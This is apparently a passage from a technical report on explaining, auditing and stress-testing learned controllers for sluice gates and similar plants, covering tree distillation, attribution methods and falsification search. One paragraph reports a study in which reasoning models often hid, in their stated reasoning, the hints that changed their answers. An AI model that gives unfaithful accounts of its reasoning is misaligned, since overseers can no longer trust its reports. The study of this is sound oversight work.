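dtControl, a program developed mainly at the Technical University of Munich, starts from a finished controller and looks for a small tree that reproduces it exactly. It can read the output of UPPAAL STRATEGO. At each node it chooses the test that sorts the actions best, measured by *entropy*, which is zero when all states in a group share an action. A group split evenly between "open" and "shut" has an entropy of 1 bit. A test that leaves three of one and one of the other on each side reduces it only to 0.81, while a test that separates the two actions completely reduces it to 0. The program repeats this until every leaf is pure.

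Decision trees shrink most when the controller allows several actions in a state. *dtControl* (Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a ten-room building with heaters in two rooms. The tree that exactly represented every action the controller allowed had 8,648 tests. When the program kept one allowed action per state, favouring the most common actions so that neighbouring states would share a leaf, the tree needed only three tests. The small tree also showed that the controller needed temperature sensors in only two of the ten rooms.

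Discarding allowed actions to shrink a tree can discard the good ones. This method cut the car's tree from 987 nodes to three, but the smaller tree always slowed the car to its minimum speed. That is safe but fails the secondary aim of staying close to the car in front. Keeping all 14 sluice gates permanently shut would be a similarly short rule. Ashok and colleagues got a better tree by letting the tests use formulas from the physics of braking. It had 11 nodes and kept every allowed action. Reading the small trees also exposed an error in the model of the car, because one tree braked when the car in front was far away.

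This trick is harder to apply to the fjord controller because Q-learning picks only the best-rated action for each state. The controller's engineers would first have to decide which other actions are good enough.

The program's 2026 successor makes that decision with a number. Kinská, Křetínský and colleagues (2026), in *dtControl 2+ε*, look for a small tree $\mathcal{T}$ with

$$|V^{\mathcal{T}}(\bar{s}) - V(\bar{s})| \le \varepsilon$$

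where $V(\bar{s})$ is the best achievable result from the starting state $\bar{s}$, and $V^{\mathcal{T}}(\bar{s})$ is the tree's result. The program removes states in which the choice hardly matters, cuts branches, and recalculates the tree's result to check that it is still within $\varepsilon$.

In their example, a robot on a hillside has to reach a repair site and slides south in 10% of its moves. The exact tree has 33 nodes. Leaving out states where the decision is irrelevant reduces it to 21 with no loss in the probability of success. Allowing that probability to fall by 0.001 reduces the tree to five nodes, which amount to "go up to the edge, then right, then down". The program found trees with at most 15 nodes for 15 of 38 standard test problems when it allowed no loss, and for 30 with $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

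How much this gives up depends on what the result measures. If it is the probability of avoiding a flood, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ permits one extra flood in a hundred runs, whereas the software that closes the Maeslant barrier is allowed to fail once in ten thousand requests. The limit also applies only to the overall result from the starting state, so the tree can act badly in any state that is rare enough. Where its rules don't apply, the tree picks an available action at random. The program also computes its own controller from a model with finitely many states, so the tree has a performance guarantee but doesn't describe a policy that somebody else has trained and installed.

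### A wind farm and a pruning study

Bruninx and colleagues measured how much performance is lost by using a readable policy on a task similar to gate control. An offshore wind farm sells its power a day ahead and pays or earns an *imbalance price* when it delivers more or less than planned. A controller can cut the farm's output when the grid has too much power. They trained a neural network to do this, using 2022 and 2023 data from Norther, a 370 MW farm off the Belgian coast, and fitted several readable policies to the network. They tested the network and the readable policies in simulation on the last six months of the data.

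Their preferred model is a sum of curves and heat maps rather than a tree. Each curve or heat map shows how one reading or a pair of readings raises or lowers the output. The fit column in the table gives $R^2$, which measures fidelity for actions on a continuous scale as the share of the variation in the network's actions that the readable policy reproduces.

| Policy | Fit to the network ($R^2$) | Imbalance cost (€ per MW per 15 minutes) | Reduction |
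|---|---|---|---|
| No control | – | 3.22 | – |
| Price threshold, common in industry | – | 1.47 | 54% |
| Tree, two levels of tests | 0.38 | 1.21 | 62% |
| Tree, three levels of tests | 0.45 | 0.75 | 77% |
| Additive model chosen with experts | 0.57 | 0.63 | 80% |
| The same, weighted by value | 0.57 | 0.58 | 82% |
| Full additive model | 0.61 | 0.36 | 89% |
| Original neural network | – | 0.21 | 93% |

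The readable policy's 82% leaves almost three times as much cost as the network's 93%. Most of that gap comes from choosing a model that people could justify, the expert version with seven effects, over the full additive model with 15. One effect that the experts replaced would have made the farm continue in the direction of its own forecast error, whatever the grid needed. Weighting the training data by money, an idea close to VIPER's weights, then cut the remaining cost by another 8% without changing the fit, so the weighted and unweighted models would have had the same fidelity score.

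Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, start with trees of up to 1,024 leaves, extracted from networks for standard control tasks, and cut them back step by step. They accept a cut only if the smaller tree passes what they call a non-inferiority test. In the most elaborate of their three methods, the average reward $R_i$ after a cut has to satisfy

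$$R_i \ge \min\big(\max(R_{i-1} - \Delta,\ \Phi),\ \Gamma\big)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the largest loss allowed per step, $\Phi$ is the lowest reward allowed, and $\Gamma$ is the original reward minus $\Delta$. Suppose the original tree scores 200, with $\Delta = 10$ and $\Phi = 160$. Versions scoring 190, 180, 170 and 160 would all pass in turn, so the final tree could score 20% lower than the first.

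In medical statistics, a non-inferiority test also has to rule out a larger loss masked by chance. This one compares only averages, which are noisy. On a simulated moon landing, the tree scored 237 with 1,024 leaves, 137 with 121, 206 with 32 and 168 with 31, with a spread of roughly 90 to 160 points around each score. The recovery between 121 and 32 leaves suggests that the change in score at a single step is weak evidence of whether a cut was harmless.

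The method's first candidates for removal are the least-visited branches. Ringer and Tokic note that some of these are crucial, so they check the reward. At a sluice, the branch for a severe storm may be the least visited, and the check protects it only if the test runs include such a storm.

### Why 98% agreement can mislead

Fidelity depends on how often the controller has to make a real choice. In the normal-water test, the learned fjord controller changed the gates about 40 times in 432 decisions. The rule "do whatever the controller did ten minutes ago" would therefore agree with it about 91% of the time, but it would miss every gate change, and those are the decisions an auditor cares about.

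A surrogate with 98% fidelity differs from the controller on about nine of the 432 decisions. The effect of these differences depends on when they occur. If they are scattered over a calm January day, and each time the surrogate opens one gate when the controller would keep all of them shut, they change the fjord's water level by about 1 mm in total. They might also add 18 gate changes, which cost 360.

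Now suppose all nine come in a row at the start of a storm, with the fjord at 0.22 m and the sea at 0.60 m. The controller shuts the gates, but the surrogate's threshold is slightly off, so it leaves all 14 open for another 90 minutes. For the next 24 hours, the sea stays too high for the fjord to drain. By the twin's flow equation, the fjord ends the day at 0.247 m under the controller, still in range. The surrogate lets in enough water to raise the level by 1.9 cm, and the streams then push it over the limit for about 14 hours. That adds roughly 840 million to the cost, although the surrogate's fidelity is the same as before.

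Errors tend to cluster like this because a fitted tree usually gets the broad regions right and the thresholds slightly wrong. An auditor can measure the clustering by calculating fidelity separately for states near the decision boundary, such as those where a plausible sensor error would change the controller's action. If 60 of the 432 states are near the boundary and all nine disagreements are among them, fidelity is 85% for those states and 100% for the rest.

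Boundary fidelity isn't enough by itself, because many disagreements at a boundary are harmless. Where training alone sets the boundary, the controller switches because two actions have about the same expected cost, so choosing the other one once makes little difference. In the storm example, a single late decision would have left the fjord in range all day, and the damage came from repeating it. But at a hard limit, such as a level difference of 1 m, a single wrong action could break a gate, and the cost function contains no term for that.

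The auditor therefore also needs the cost of each disagreement. Bastani and colleagues prove that these costs add up to the whole difference in performance. For a surrogate $\hat\sigma$, in terms of expected total cost $J$,

$$J(\hat\sigma) - J(\sigma) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t Q_t(s_t, \hat\sigma(s_t)) - Q_t(s_t, \sigma(s_t))\Big]$$

where the states $s_t$ are those that the surrogate itself reaches, and $Q_t$ assumes that the original policy takes over after the step. They also construct a case in which fidelity ranks two surrogates the wrong way round. A program walks along a corridor with a prize behind a door near the left end and a slightly smaller prize at the right end. With runs of 30 steps, the policy "always go left" disagrees with the best policy at a rate of only 1 in 30, but it walks past the door and wins nothing. "Always go right" disagrees almost everywhere and wins nearly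 the full amount.

At Hvide Sande, an auditor could estimate how much these disagreements matter by running the digital twin twice from each disputed state, once with each action, and reporting the largest differences along with the total. The report should also count gate movements separately. Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, fitted a tree with seven levels of tests to a network that balances a pole on a cart. The tree succeeded in all 50 test runs, but it reversed the motor far more often than the network did. The evidence is weak, because this is a student project and its figures for the pole's swing contradict each other, but the mechanism is plausible. A tree jumps between fixed outputs at its thresholds, and at a sluice those jumps would wear out the gates.

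### Whether to deploy an opaque controller at all

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin would avoid the fidelity problem by using a readable model from the start. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that always matched the model could replace it. She proposes that nobody should deploy an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable one performs equally well. She expects that such a readable model often exists, because when many models tie for the best score, as they do under underspecification, at least one is likely to be simple.

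Others put performance first. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the philosopher Alex John London points out that doctors have long prescribed drugs before anyone understood why they worked, and argues that careful testing matters more than explanation. On this view, operators can install the better-performing controller and examine it afterwards, using surrogates or methods that explain one decision at a time.

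Much of the dispute is about whether an equally good readable controller exists, which depends on the task. Kinská and colleagues found that a tree with a single node came within 0.01 of the best result in 18 of their 38 problems, which supports Rudin's expectation. Bastani and colleagues balanced a pole perfectly with a three-node tree. For a simulated running robot, though, their tree needed 9,757 nodes, too many for anyone to read, to get within about 4% of the network. Ringer and Tokic's trees lost over 40% of the network's reward on a similar robot and more than half on a walking one, even with up to 1,024 leaves. The wind farm falls between these extremes.

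A fair comparison also has to consider what operators would install otherwise. Bruninx and colleagues say that wind farms rarely deploy controllers like their neural network because nobody can see how they work. If the realistic alternative is the price threshold, the readable policy raises the saving from 54% to 82%, and operators would not get the network's 93% in practice. For the fjord, nobody has reported how the learned controllers compare with the best tree of, say, 15 nodes, which would settle the question.

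Rudin's case also assumes that people can use a readable model, and the evidence for this is thinner than the literature on trees suggests. Ringer and Tokic measure readability by counting leaves and say that user studies are still necessary. Kinská and colleagues treat 15 nodes as a size people can understand, without testing this on anyone. In an experiment by Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), people answered questions about a model faster and more accurately when they saw it as a table than as a tree. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) showed people simple formulas for predicting apartment prices. People were better at predicting the output of a short, visible formula but worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to look at.

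Following one decision is much easier than understanding a whole policy. A balanced tree with 1,024 leaves needs only ten tests per decision, so an inspector can check why a gate opened at 04:00 in a minute or two. But reading all 385 leaves of the 769-node tree for Pong would take nearly six and a half hours at one minute per leaf. If the fjord controller's trees were that large, each would be replaced when a new forecast arrived, before anyone could finish reading it.

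## Explaining single decisions by changing the inputs

After an event, an operator usually has a question about one decision, such as why the gates opened at 03:10. A readable tree answers it with the tests along a single branch. With an opaque controller, the operator can run the policy again on the readings from 03:10, change some of them, and see whether the action changes. This can produce three kinds of answer:

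- A *probe* sweeps one input across a range, holds the others at their recorded values, and plots the action.
- An *attribution* divides the output among the inputs, with a number for each.
- A *counterfactual* is the smallest change to the inputs that would have led to a different action.

### One decision at 03:10

The controller and all the numbers in this example are invented. At 03:10 the fjord is at 0.06 m, the sea is at 0.16 m and the wind is 9 m/s. The controller goes from one open gate to 14 and lets seawater in. Its rule, which the operator doesn't know, is to open 14 gates if the fjord is below 0.10 m, the sea is higher than the fjord and the wind is at least 8 m/s. Otherwise it opens one.

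The operator starts with probes. Each of the three plots has a single step between one gate and 14.

| Input | Reading at 03:10 | 14 gates open when the reading is | Change that would have left one gate open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fjord level | 0.06 m | Below 0.10 m | 4 cm higher |
| Sea level | 0.16 m | Above 0.06 m | 10 cm lower |
| Wind | 9 m/s | 8 m/s or more | Just over 1 m/s weaker |

Probes that vary one input at a time are easy to read, but they can miss effects that depend on a combination of inputs. If the wind had been 6 m/s, sweeping the fjord level would have given a flat line at one gate, and the operator might have concluded that the level didn't matter. Testing every combination of the three inputs would reveal the effect, but with 100 values per input that takes a million runs instead of 300.

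The simplest attribution uses the *gradient*, the rate at which the output changes when one input changes very slightly. Here it is zero for all three inputs because no reading is exactly at a threshold. Any decision tree with fixed actions has the same problem. Gradients work better for neural networks whose output varies smoothly.

*Shapley values* use larger changes. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. For a set $F$ of $n$ inputs, input $i$ gets

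$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $v(S)$ is the controller's average output when it has the real readings for the inputs in $S$ and stand-ins for the rest. The formula reveals the real readings one at a time and averages the effect of reading $i$ over every possible order.

Suppose the stand-ins come from a calm day, with the fjord at 0.12 m, the sea at 0.05 m and a wind of 6 m/s. The controller opens one gate in that state, so there are 13 extra gates to explain. The number of open gates jumps from 1 to 14 only when the last of the three real readings replaces its stand-in. Each reading comes last in two of the six possible orders, so each is credited with 13 × 2/6 = 4.33 gates.

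If the reference day instead had a wind of 10 m/s and was otherwise the same, revealing the real wind would change nothing, so the wind would get 0 and the two levels would get 6.5 each. Both results are correct. The first explains why the controller opened more gates than on a calm day, and the second explains why it opened more than on a windy one, so an attribution means little without its reference.

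Three inputs have eight subsets, but 30 have more than a billion. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) therefore trains a second network to estimate the Shapley values. The estimates have to be updated whenever the policy changes, which at Hvide Sande could be every six hours.

For a counterfactual, the operator looks for the nearest state $s'$ in which the controller would have taken the other action $a'$:

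$$\min_{s'} \sum_i \frac{|s'_i - s_i|}{u_i} \quad \text{such that} \quad \sigma(s') = a'$$

Someone has to choose the scales $u_i$, which make centimetres comparable with metres per second. The table shows the size of each change from the probes, divided by each of two possible sets of scales.

| Scale (fjord, sea, wind) | Fjord | Sea | Wind | Nearest counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual variation over a season (5 cm, 30 cm, 4 m/s) | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.25 | "If the wind had been below 8 m/s" |
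| Possible sensor error (1 cm, 15 cm, 0.5 m/s) | 4.00 | 0.67 | 2.00 | "If the sea had been no higher than the fjord" |

The second answer is more useful to a maintenance engineer, because an error as large as the one Nielsen found in the real sea gauge could have changed this decision.

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), which covers more than 250 papers, reports that counterfactuals are still rare in this field. They are most helpful when someone can act on them. *From Facts to Foils* (2025), a study of explanations for smart homes and similar environments, found that when nobody could change any of the relevant conditions, a counterfactual differed from an ordinary causal explanation only in its wording. A counterfactual about a gauge reading should therefore be more useful to a gate operator than one about the wind, because the operator can check the gauge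 but can't change the wind.

### A compressed-air controller

*Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (Bezold, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) applies probes and both kinds of attribution to a learned controller for a tool factory's compressed air. The factory has two variable-speed compressors and one that is either on or off. The controller's inputs are the pressure, a forecast of demand up to 25 seconds ahead, and each compressor's current output. Like a gate controller, it has to switch equipment at some threshold, here the demand at which another compressor is needed.

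The researchers trained the controller in simulation and examined it in three steps:

1. They swept the forecast demand from zero to three times the largest compressor's capacity, at five fixed pressures between 7.9 and 8.3 bar.
2. They calculated gradients in 800 random states and averaged their sizes for each input.
3. They calculated Shapley values for 120 states with SHAP, the standard method for estimating them, using 1,024 random states as stand-ins. They also examined individual decisions at nine combinations of pressure and demand.

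In a version with one compressor, the probes showed output rising smoothly with forecast demand. With three compressors, it rose in jumps, which Bezold and colleagues interpret as the thresholds for bringing in another machine. They plot the jumps but don't list the demands at which they occur, which an engineer would need to check the thresholds. The system's upper limit is 8 bar, so three of the five probe pressures test how the controller reacts to excess pressure rather than how it normally runs.

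Gradients and Shapley values both ranked pressure first, but their rankings of the other inputs sometimes differed. In the version with three compressors and a three-step forecast, the Shapley values ranked one compressor's current output above the first forecast value, while the gradients ranked it below.

The Shapley values also describe the sum of the compressor settings, so a reading that raises one compressor's setting by 0.3 and lowers another's by 0.3 has a total contribution of zero. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) shows that Shapley's conditions require a separate attribution for each output. A controller that moved 14 gates individually would therefore need a separate attribution for each gate.

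Bezold and colleagues could not establish whether the compressors' current outputs got low importance values because they matter little or because pressure and demand usually determine the decision first. The controller saved about 4% of the energy on one representative day of factory data. The researchers leave longer evaluations and real-world deployment to future work, and say that safety-critical use would need more research on rare and adversarial conditions.

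They judged the explanations mainly by whether they made physical sense. This is a weak test, because an explanation can look sensible and still be wrong about the controller. For comparison, they calculated Shapley values after only five rounds of training, and a compressor's current output ranked above pressure. They concluded that attributions are informative only once a policy is reasonably good. But the odd ranking may have accurately described a bad policy, and an auditor would want to see that.

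### Correlated readings and impossible states

On the Danish west coast, strong wind and high water often come together, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed to a decision. Suppose half of all recorded states are stormy, with strong wind and a high sea, and the other half are calm, with light wind and a low sea. Suppose also that a controller ignores the wind and opens 14 gates when the sea is low and none when it is high, for an average of seven. In a storm, an attribution has to account for seven fewer gates than average.

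| Stand-ins for hidden readings | Sea level | Wind |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn independently of the known readings | −7 | 0 |
| Drawn only from records that match the known readings | −3.5 | −3.5 |

The first row correctly describes the controller, but calculating it requires the controller's response to a strong wind with a low sea, which never happens in the records. The second row uses only recorded combinations. In these, a strong wind always comes with a high sea, so the wind gets half the credit for a decision it didn't affect. An operator who relied on the second row might replace a wind sensor that the controller ignores.

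*Feature Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) describes the same dilemma. Methods that treat inputs as independent break the real links between them, while methods that respect those links can credit an effect as if it were a cause. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that no ranking of strongly correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. In one of its tests, the order of two inputs with slightly different true effects flipped 48% of the time with one version of Shapley values and 34% with another.

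Some probes create physically impossible states. The real fjord controller receives the two water levels and a separate input for which is higher. If an engineer lowers the sea from 0.16 m to 0.00 m but leaves that input at "sea higher", the engineer can't infer from the controller's action how it behaves in service. The engineer has to change both inputs together.

*Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) fills in hidden readings from the most similar recorded cases to avoid implausible states. In a rare storm, though, even those cases may not be very similar to the current one. Other methods use a model to generate realistic states, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that this model may be unfaithful too.

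Testing only inputs close to the recorded ones can also hide the fault an auditor is looking for. To expose the rule that followed the clock, an engineer has to keep the sea level constant and vary the time of day, which creates states that never occurred in training. The gates would still open and shut on schedule, even though the sea level hadn't changed. An unfamiliar state is therefore worth testing if it could really occur or if a faulty sensor could report it.

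### Decisions made for later effects

A controller may open a gate now because of a forecast for tomorrow. *Hierarchical Causal Abduction* (Naagarajan, Wagner and Streif, 2026) gives the example of a greenhouse that must stay below 25°C. It is 22°C inside, but the forecast sunshine would raise it to 28°C, so the controller starts cooling early. Naagarajan and colleagues argue that SHAP and LIME (which fits a simple formula around one decision) usually attribute such an action to the current readings.

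Their own method works with model predictive control. It identifies the limits that constrain the plan, removes the action, and checks whether a limit would then be broken. It also uses a map of physical causes and past data. In the greenhouse, its explanations scored 0.478 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how well they matched explanations written by people, compared with 0.311 for LIME. After two or three days spent adjusting the method to a particular system, the score rose to about 0.88. However, the method needs access to the optimisation problem and its limits, and they leave black-box learned controllers to future work.

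The fjord controller is harder to explain this way because the forecast isn't an input. Kristjansen and colleagues put the forecast in the training simulation, since training a controller to handle every possible forecast would have been infeasible. If the gates open at 03:10 to make room for high water on Thursday, changing the inputs can't reveal that reason.

An engineer could instead remove Thursday's high water from the forecast, train new controllers, and check what they do with the readings from 03:10. Each controller takes an hour to train, so this is practical after an event, but the engineer would need to train several for each forecast to allow for differences between training runs.

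Beechey and Şimşek propose explaining the expected outcome as well as the action. They hide a reading for one decision, let the policy act normally afterwards, and measure how the expected total reward changes. This accounts for later effects but still divides them among the current inputs.

*Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method that changes the actions instead of the readings to find the closest alternative sequence of actions that would have led to a better result. This suits Hvide Sande well because a single decision there rarely matters much. With the January flows from the earlier example, the method might show that opening all 14 gates for seven more ten-minute periods, instead of keeping them shut, would have left the fjord about 1 cm lower.

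### Whether explanations help people

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim et al., 2025) tested counterfactuals on 70 people without AI expertise. They watched a simulated robot struggle to make coffee in a game-like world after the researchers had moved, blocked or removed an object. Some also saw generated pictures of what the world should have looked like for the robot to act correctly. Those who saw the pictures identified the cause of the robot's difficulty 65% of the time, compared with 27% for the others. Guessing would have been right about 6% of the time.

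The effect is large, but the researchers had deliberately trained a brittle robot, and the comparison group got no explanation. Participants who saw the pictures also reported more trust in the robot, even though it failed in all four scenarios.

Other studies asked people to predict what a program would do next. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), people who read explanations written by a language model had 4 to 18 times the odds of predicting correctly, depending on the comparison. The comparisons included two other kinds of explanation and no explanation. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), 21 participants answered more prediction questions correctly with the paper's explanations than with an existing kind.

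Asking people to predict a controller's actions is a reasonable test of whether they understand it, but *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that people may predict many single actions without understanding the overall plan. Most decisions at a sluice leave the gates as they are, so a useful test would concentrate on the decisions that move them.

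In the largest of these experiments, reported in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) showed eight versions of Shapley values to 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, who carried out 3,735 case reviews. None of the versions reliably made the reviewers' decisions more accurate, but several made the reviewers more confident. The three with the strongest effect on confidence raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by about 50% to 60%. Standard technical scores, such as how few inputs an explanation highlights, didn't predict which explanations people would find clear.

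The tasks probably explain much of the difference. Participants in the coffee and prediction studies answered questions about the program, which is what the explanations described. The fraud analysts had to judge whether the case itself was risky, and knowing which inputs raised a model's score doesn't show whether the score is right. A guard deciding whether to overrule a gate controller has a similar task. None of these experiments tested people who run gates or industrial plants, so it is unclear how much explanations would help them.

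### Reasons stated by language models

A language model can put the explanation for another system's decision into words. *Explainable Control Framework (XCF) based on Fuzzy Model-Agnostic Explanation* (2026) uses one to turn rules extracted from a pendulum controller into a readable paragraph. Naagarajan and colleagues use GPT-4o in the same way, after their method has identified the cause. A language model that controlled a gate could also state its reasons, but these would be more output from the same model and might not match what drove the action. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by adding hints to quiz questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models date from early 2025, and answering quiz questions is very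 different from controlling gates, but operators could use the same kind of test. If a controller's stated reason for opening the gates is strong wind, they can run the decision again with light wind and see whether the gates stay shut.

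## Testing and proving where the controller switches

An explanation of the decision at 03:10 doesn't reveal what the controller would do in states that haven't occurred. Engineers can examine those states with three methods. Random simulation estimates how often the controller fails. Directed search tries to find a specific failure that anyone can then reproduce. Formal verification can rule out a kind of failure completely, but only within a mathematical model of the controller and its surroundings.

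### How many storms without a failure

Random simulation works like this:

1. Define a failure, such as the fjord leaving its safe range at any time in three days.
2. Draw a starting level, a course of the sea and wind, and boat arrivals at random, as often as each would occur in service.
3. Run the controller and record whether it failed.
4. Repeat this $n$ times.

If $k$ runs fail, the estimated failure rate is $k/n$. If none fail, the estimate is zero, but the true rate could still be well above zero. Let $p$ be the probability of failure in one run. The chance of seeing no failure in $n$ independent runs is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance drops to 5%:

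$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996.

| Independent runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 36,000 | 1 in 12,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

Kristjansen and colleagues simulated each controller 100 times in each of three stretches of 2018, and the learned controllers never left the safe range. The 3% bound covers only variation in boat arrivals, because nothing else varied between the 100 runs. The experiment had only three trials for the weather, one per stretch. Even if the researchers had picked the stretches at random, three successes would be compatible with a controller that fails in six out of ten such stretches.

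Showing that a controller meets a target of $10^{-5}$, the order of magnitude required of the Maeslant barrier's software, takes about 300,000 trials without a failure, or about 474,000 if one fails. A barrier that closes once a year can't provide that many, and 300,000 three-day runs at the Hvide Sande sluice would take almost 2,500 years. The policy there would also change up to four times a day, and trials of an old policy don't count towards the new one.

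Simulation makes large numbers of test runs possible. At about 0.6 seconds per episode, the speed of the fjord controller's training, one computer would take 50 hours to complete 300,000 runs. It could complete 36,000 in the six hours before the next forecast.

Engineers can do fewer runs if they test only severe storms. Suppose these storms make up 1% of all three-day periods and the controller never fails in the other 99%. A failure rate of 1 in 1,000 within storms then meets the overall target, and 3,000 storm runs are enough to show it. This reduction depends on the assumption that the controller never fails outside severe storms, which needs its own evidence.

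More runs don't help if the simulator is wrong. Suppose engineers think there is a 1% chance that it omits a fault that would make the controller fail in one run out of ten. That possibility alone adds 0.01 × 0.1 = $10^{-3}$ to the failure probability, a hundred times the target.

Dursunoglu and Dursunoglu (2026), in *Compound Environmental Operating Stress and Cyber-Induced Pump Disruption in Water Distribution Networks*, describe two such errors in their simulations of pump failures in two standard model networks. In early versions, changing the control settings altered a tank's level before the failure began. The simulator's ordinary rule for starting the pump at a low tank level could also override the forced shutdown, so the pump could keep running during a simulated failure. They fixed both errors, then paired each run with an identical one without a pump failure and checked that the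 two matched before the failure and that the pump actually stopped. Even so, they don't treat their 240 configurations as independent field trials, and they limit their claims to the moments they sampled, 15 minutes apart. A tester at a sluice would similarly have to check that a simulated gate shuts when the controller orders it to.

### Searching for the worst storm

Random runs waste most of their effort on days when nothing could go wrong. A directed search uses the result of each run to choose the next one. For this it needs a measure of how close a run came to failing. For the fjord's safe range, that can be the smallest distance to either limit during the run:

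$$m = \min_t \,\min\big(h_f(t) - 0.00,\; 0.25 - h_f(t)\big)$$

A negative $m$ means the fjord's water level left the range. The learned controllers came closest to this in low water, with a margin of 3.5 cm. A random test records all three stretches as passes, while a search would start from the low-water stretch and make its conditions harder.

*Falsification* is the general name for searching for an input that breaks a requirement. SobolBox, written by Sarthak Das, is one such tool among the entrants described by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. It tests neural networks on their own, but the same procedure would work for storms:

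1. Describe a storm by a few numbers, such as the peak sea level, its timing and the wind speed, and set a realistic range for each.
2. Spread a first batch of storms over these ranges. SobolBox uses a Sobol sequence, which covers the space more evenly than random draws.
3. Simulate each storm and calculate $m$. If any value is negative, report that storm and stop.
4. Otherwise, take the storms with the smallest margins and vary them, keeping changes that reduce $m$.
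5. Stop when $m$ becomes negative or no longer falls.

*Adaptive stress testing* uses reinforcement learning to search for failures and gives extra reward for likely disturbances, so it favours plausible failures over those caused by freak storms.

An engineer can confirm a reported failure by rerunning that storm. A search that finds no failure is much weaker evidence, because it may have got stuck near a storm that is worse than similar storms but not the worst overall. SobolBox can also return a verdict that a requirement is safe, but Das describes those verdicts as high-confidence and unsound, meaning they aren't proof.

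### REGUARD

A search for the lowest margin tends to find a flood that no controller could have drained. Hè, Jin and Apostolaki avoid this in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers* by searching for the largest regret, or shortfall from the best achievable result. Their program, REGUARD, tests controllers for computer networks, where available bandwidth and traffic take the place of weather.

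They tested three learned controllers. Pensieve chooses the quality of streamed video, Sage sets how fast a computer sends data, and Park assigns jobs to servers. Nobody can calculate the best achievable result exactly, so REGUARD uses a stand-in. For Sage and Park, this is the best result among several established hand-written algorithms. For Pensieve, it is a calculation that knows the next few steps. The regret of a controller $\pi$ in a scenario $e$ is then

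$$\hat R(e) = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi} J(\pi'; e) - J(\pi; e)$$

where $J$ is the total reward and $\Pi$ the set of reference policies. The search for Sage runs as follows:

1. A second learned program, the searcher, picks the bandwidth for the next moment, within limits that keep the scenario realistic. In some set-ups it also picks the delay and the share of lost data.
2. Sage and the hand-written algorithms each run separately under those conditions.
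3. The searcher receives a reward equal to the regret, so it gains nothing from conditions in which every algorithm does badly.
4. Over many runs, the searcher learns to produce scenarios with a high regret.

In the scenarios REGUARD found, the three controllers did 43% to 64% worse than was achievable. In one, Sage sent 94% less data than BBR, a widely used conventional algorithm. Random testing would have made Park look much better, since its average gap on a normalised scale was 0.0004 in random scenarios and 0.33 in REGUARD's.

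Hè and colleagues then turned the failures into guard rules. REGUARD compares the controller's actions with those of the better algorithm, marks the states in which the controller earns less reward than it could, and labels each with a correction: back off, push harder or leave the action unchanged. A rule-learning program condenses the labels into short conditions whose thresholds come from normal operation.

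Park's rules revealed a simple weakness in the controller. Park has ten servers of different speeds, and in the difficult scenarios the controller sent 76% of all jobs to one of the slowest, compared with 6% in normal traffic. At least one fast server was idle 98% of the time. One rule marks a state as risky when a small job arrives, the slow server is already clearly busier than the least busy one, and the fastest server has room. Another rule keeps the fastest server available to the controller in such states.

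Hè and colleagues say that the rules closed 79% to 85% of the gap, although their detailed results for Park give about 73%. The rules also didn't harm normal performance. With them, Sage's gap in normal traffic fell from 0.009 to 0.006, while three ways of retraining Sage on difficult scenarios raised it to between 0.078 and 0.148. The researchers then searched again for failures of the protected controllers and learned new rules from all the evidence collected. After three such rounds, the average gap that a new search could find had fallen by 75% for Pensieve and by more than 90% for the other two.

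The regret that REGUARD finds is a lower bound on the worst case, so the controller's worst failure is at least this bad. An owner deciding whether to install a controller needs an upper bound. Hè and colleagues prove that the true worst case exceeds the one found by at most $\varepsilon + \delta$, where $\varepsilon$ measures how far the search fell short and $\delta$ measures how far the reference policy is from the best possible one. But an operator normally can't know $\varepsilon$ without already knowing the worst case.

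At Hvide Sande, the hand-written baseline rules and a record of the guards' decisions could serve as reference policies. The search would then look for storms that a guard would have handled better than the controller.

### Finding the switch by bisection

A slightly misplaced threshold can cause the fjord to flood, as happened with the surrogate that had 98% fidelity, and a test that samples whole storms may never reach states near the threshold. *Boundary testing* locates the threshold directly, using only the policy and two states in which the policy chooses different actions.

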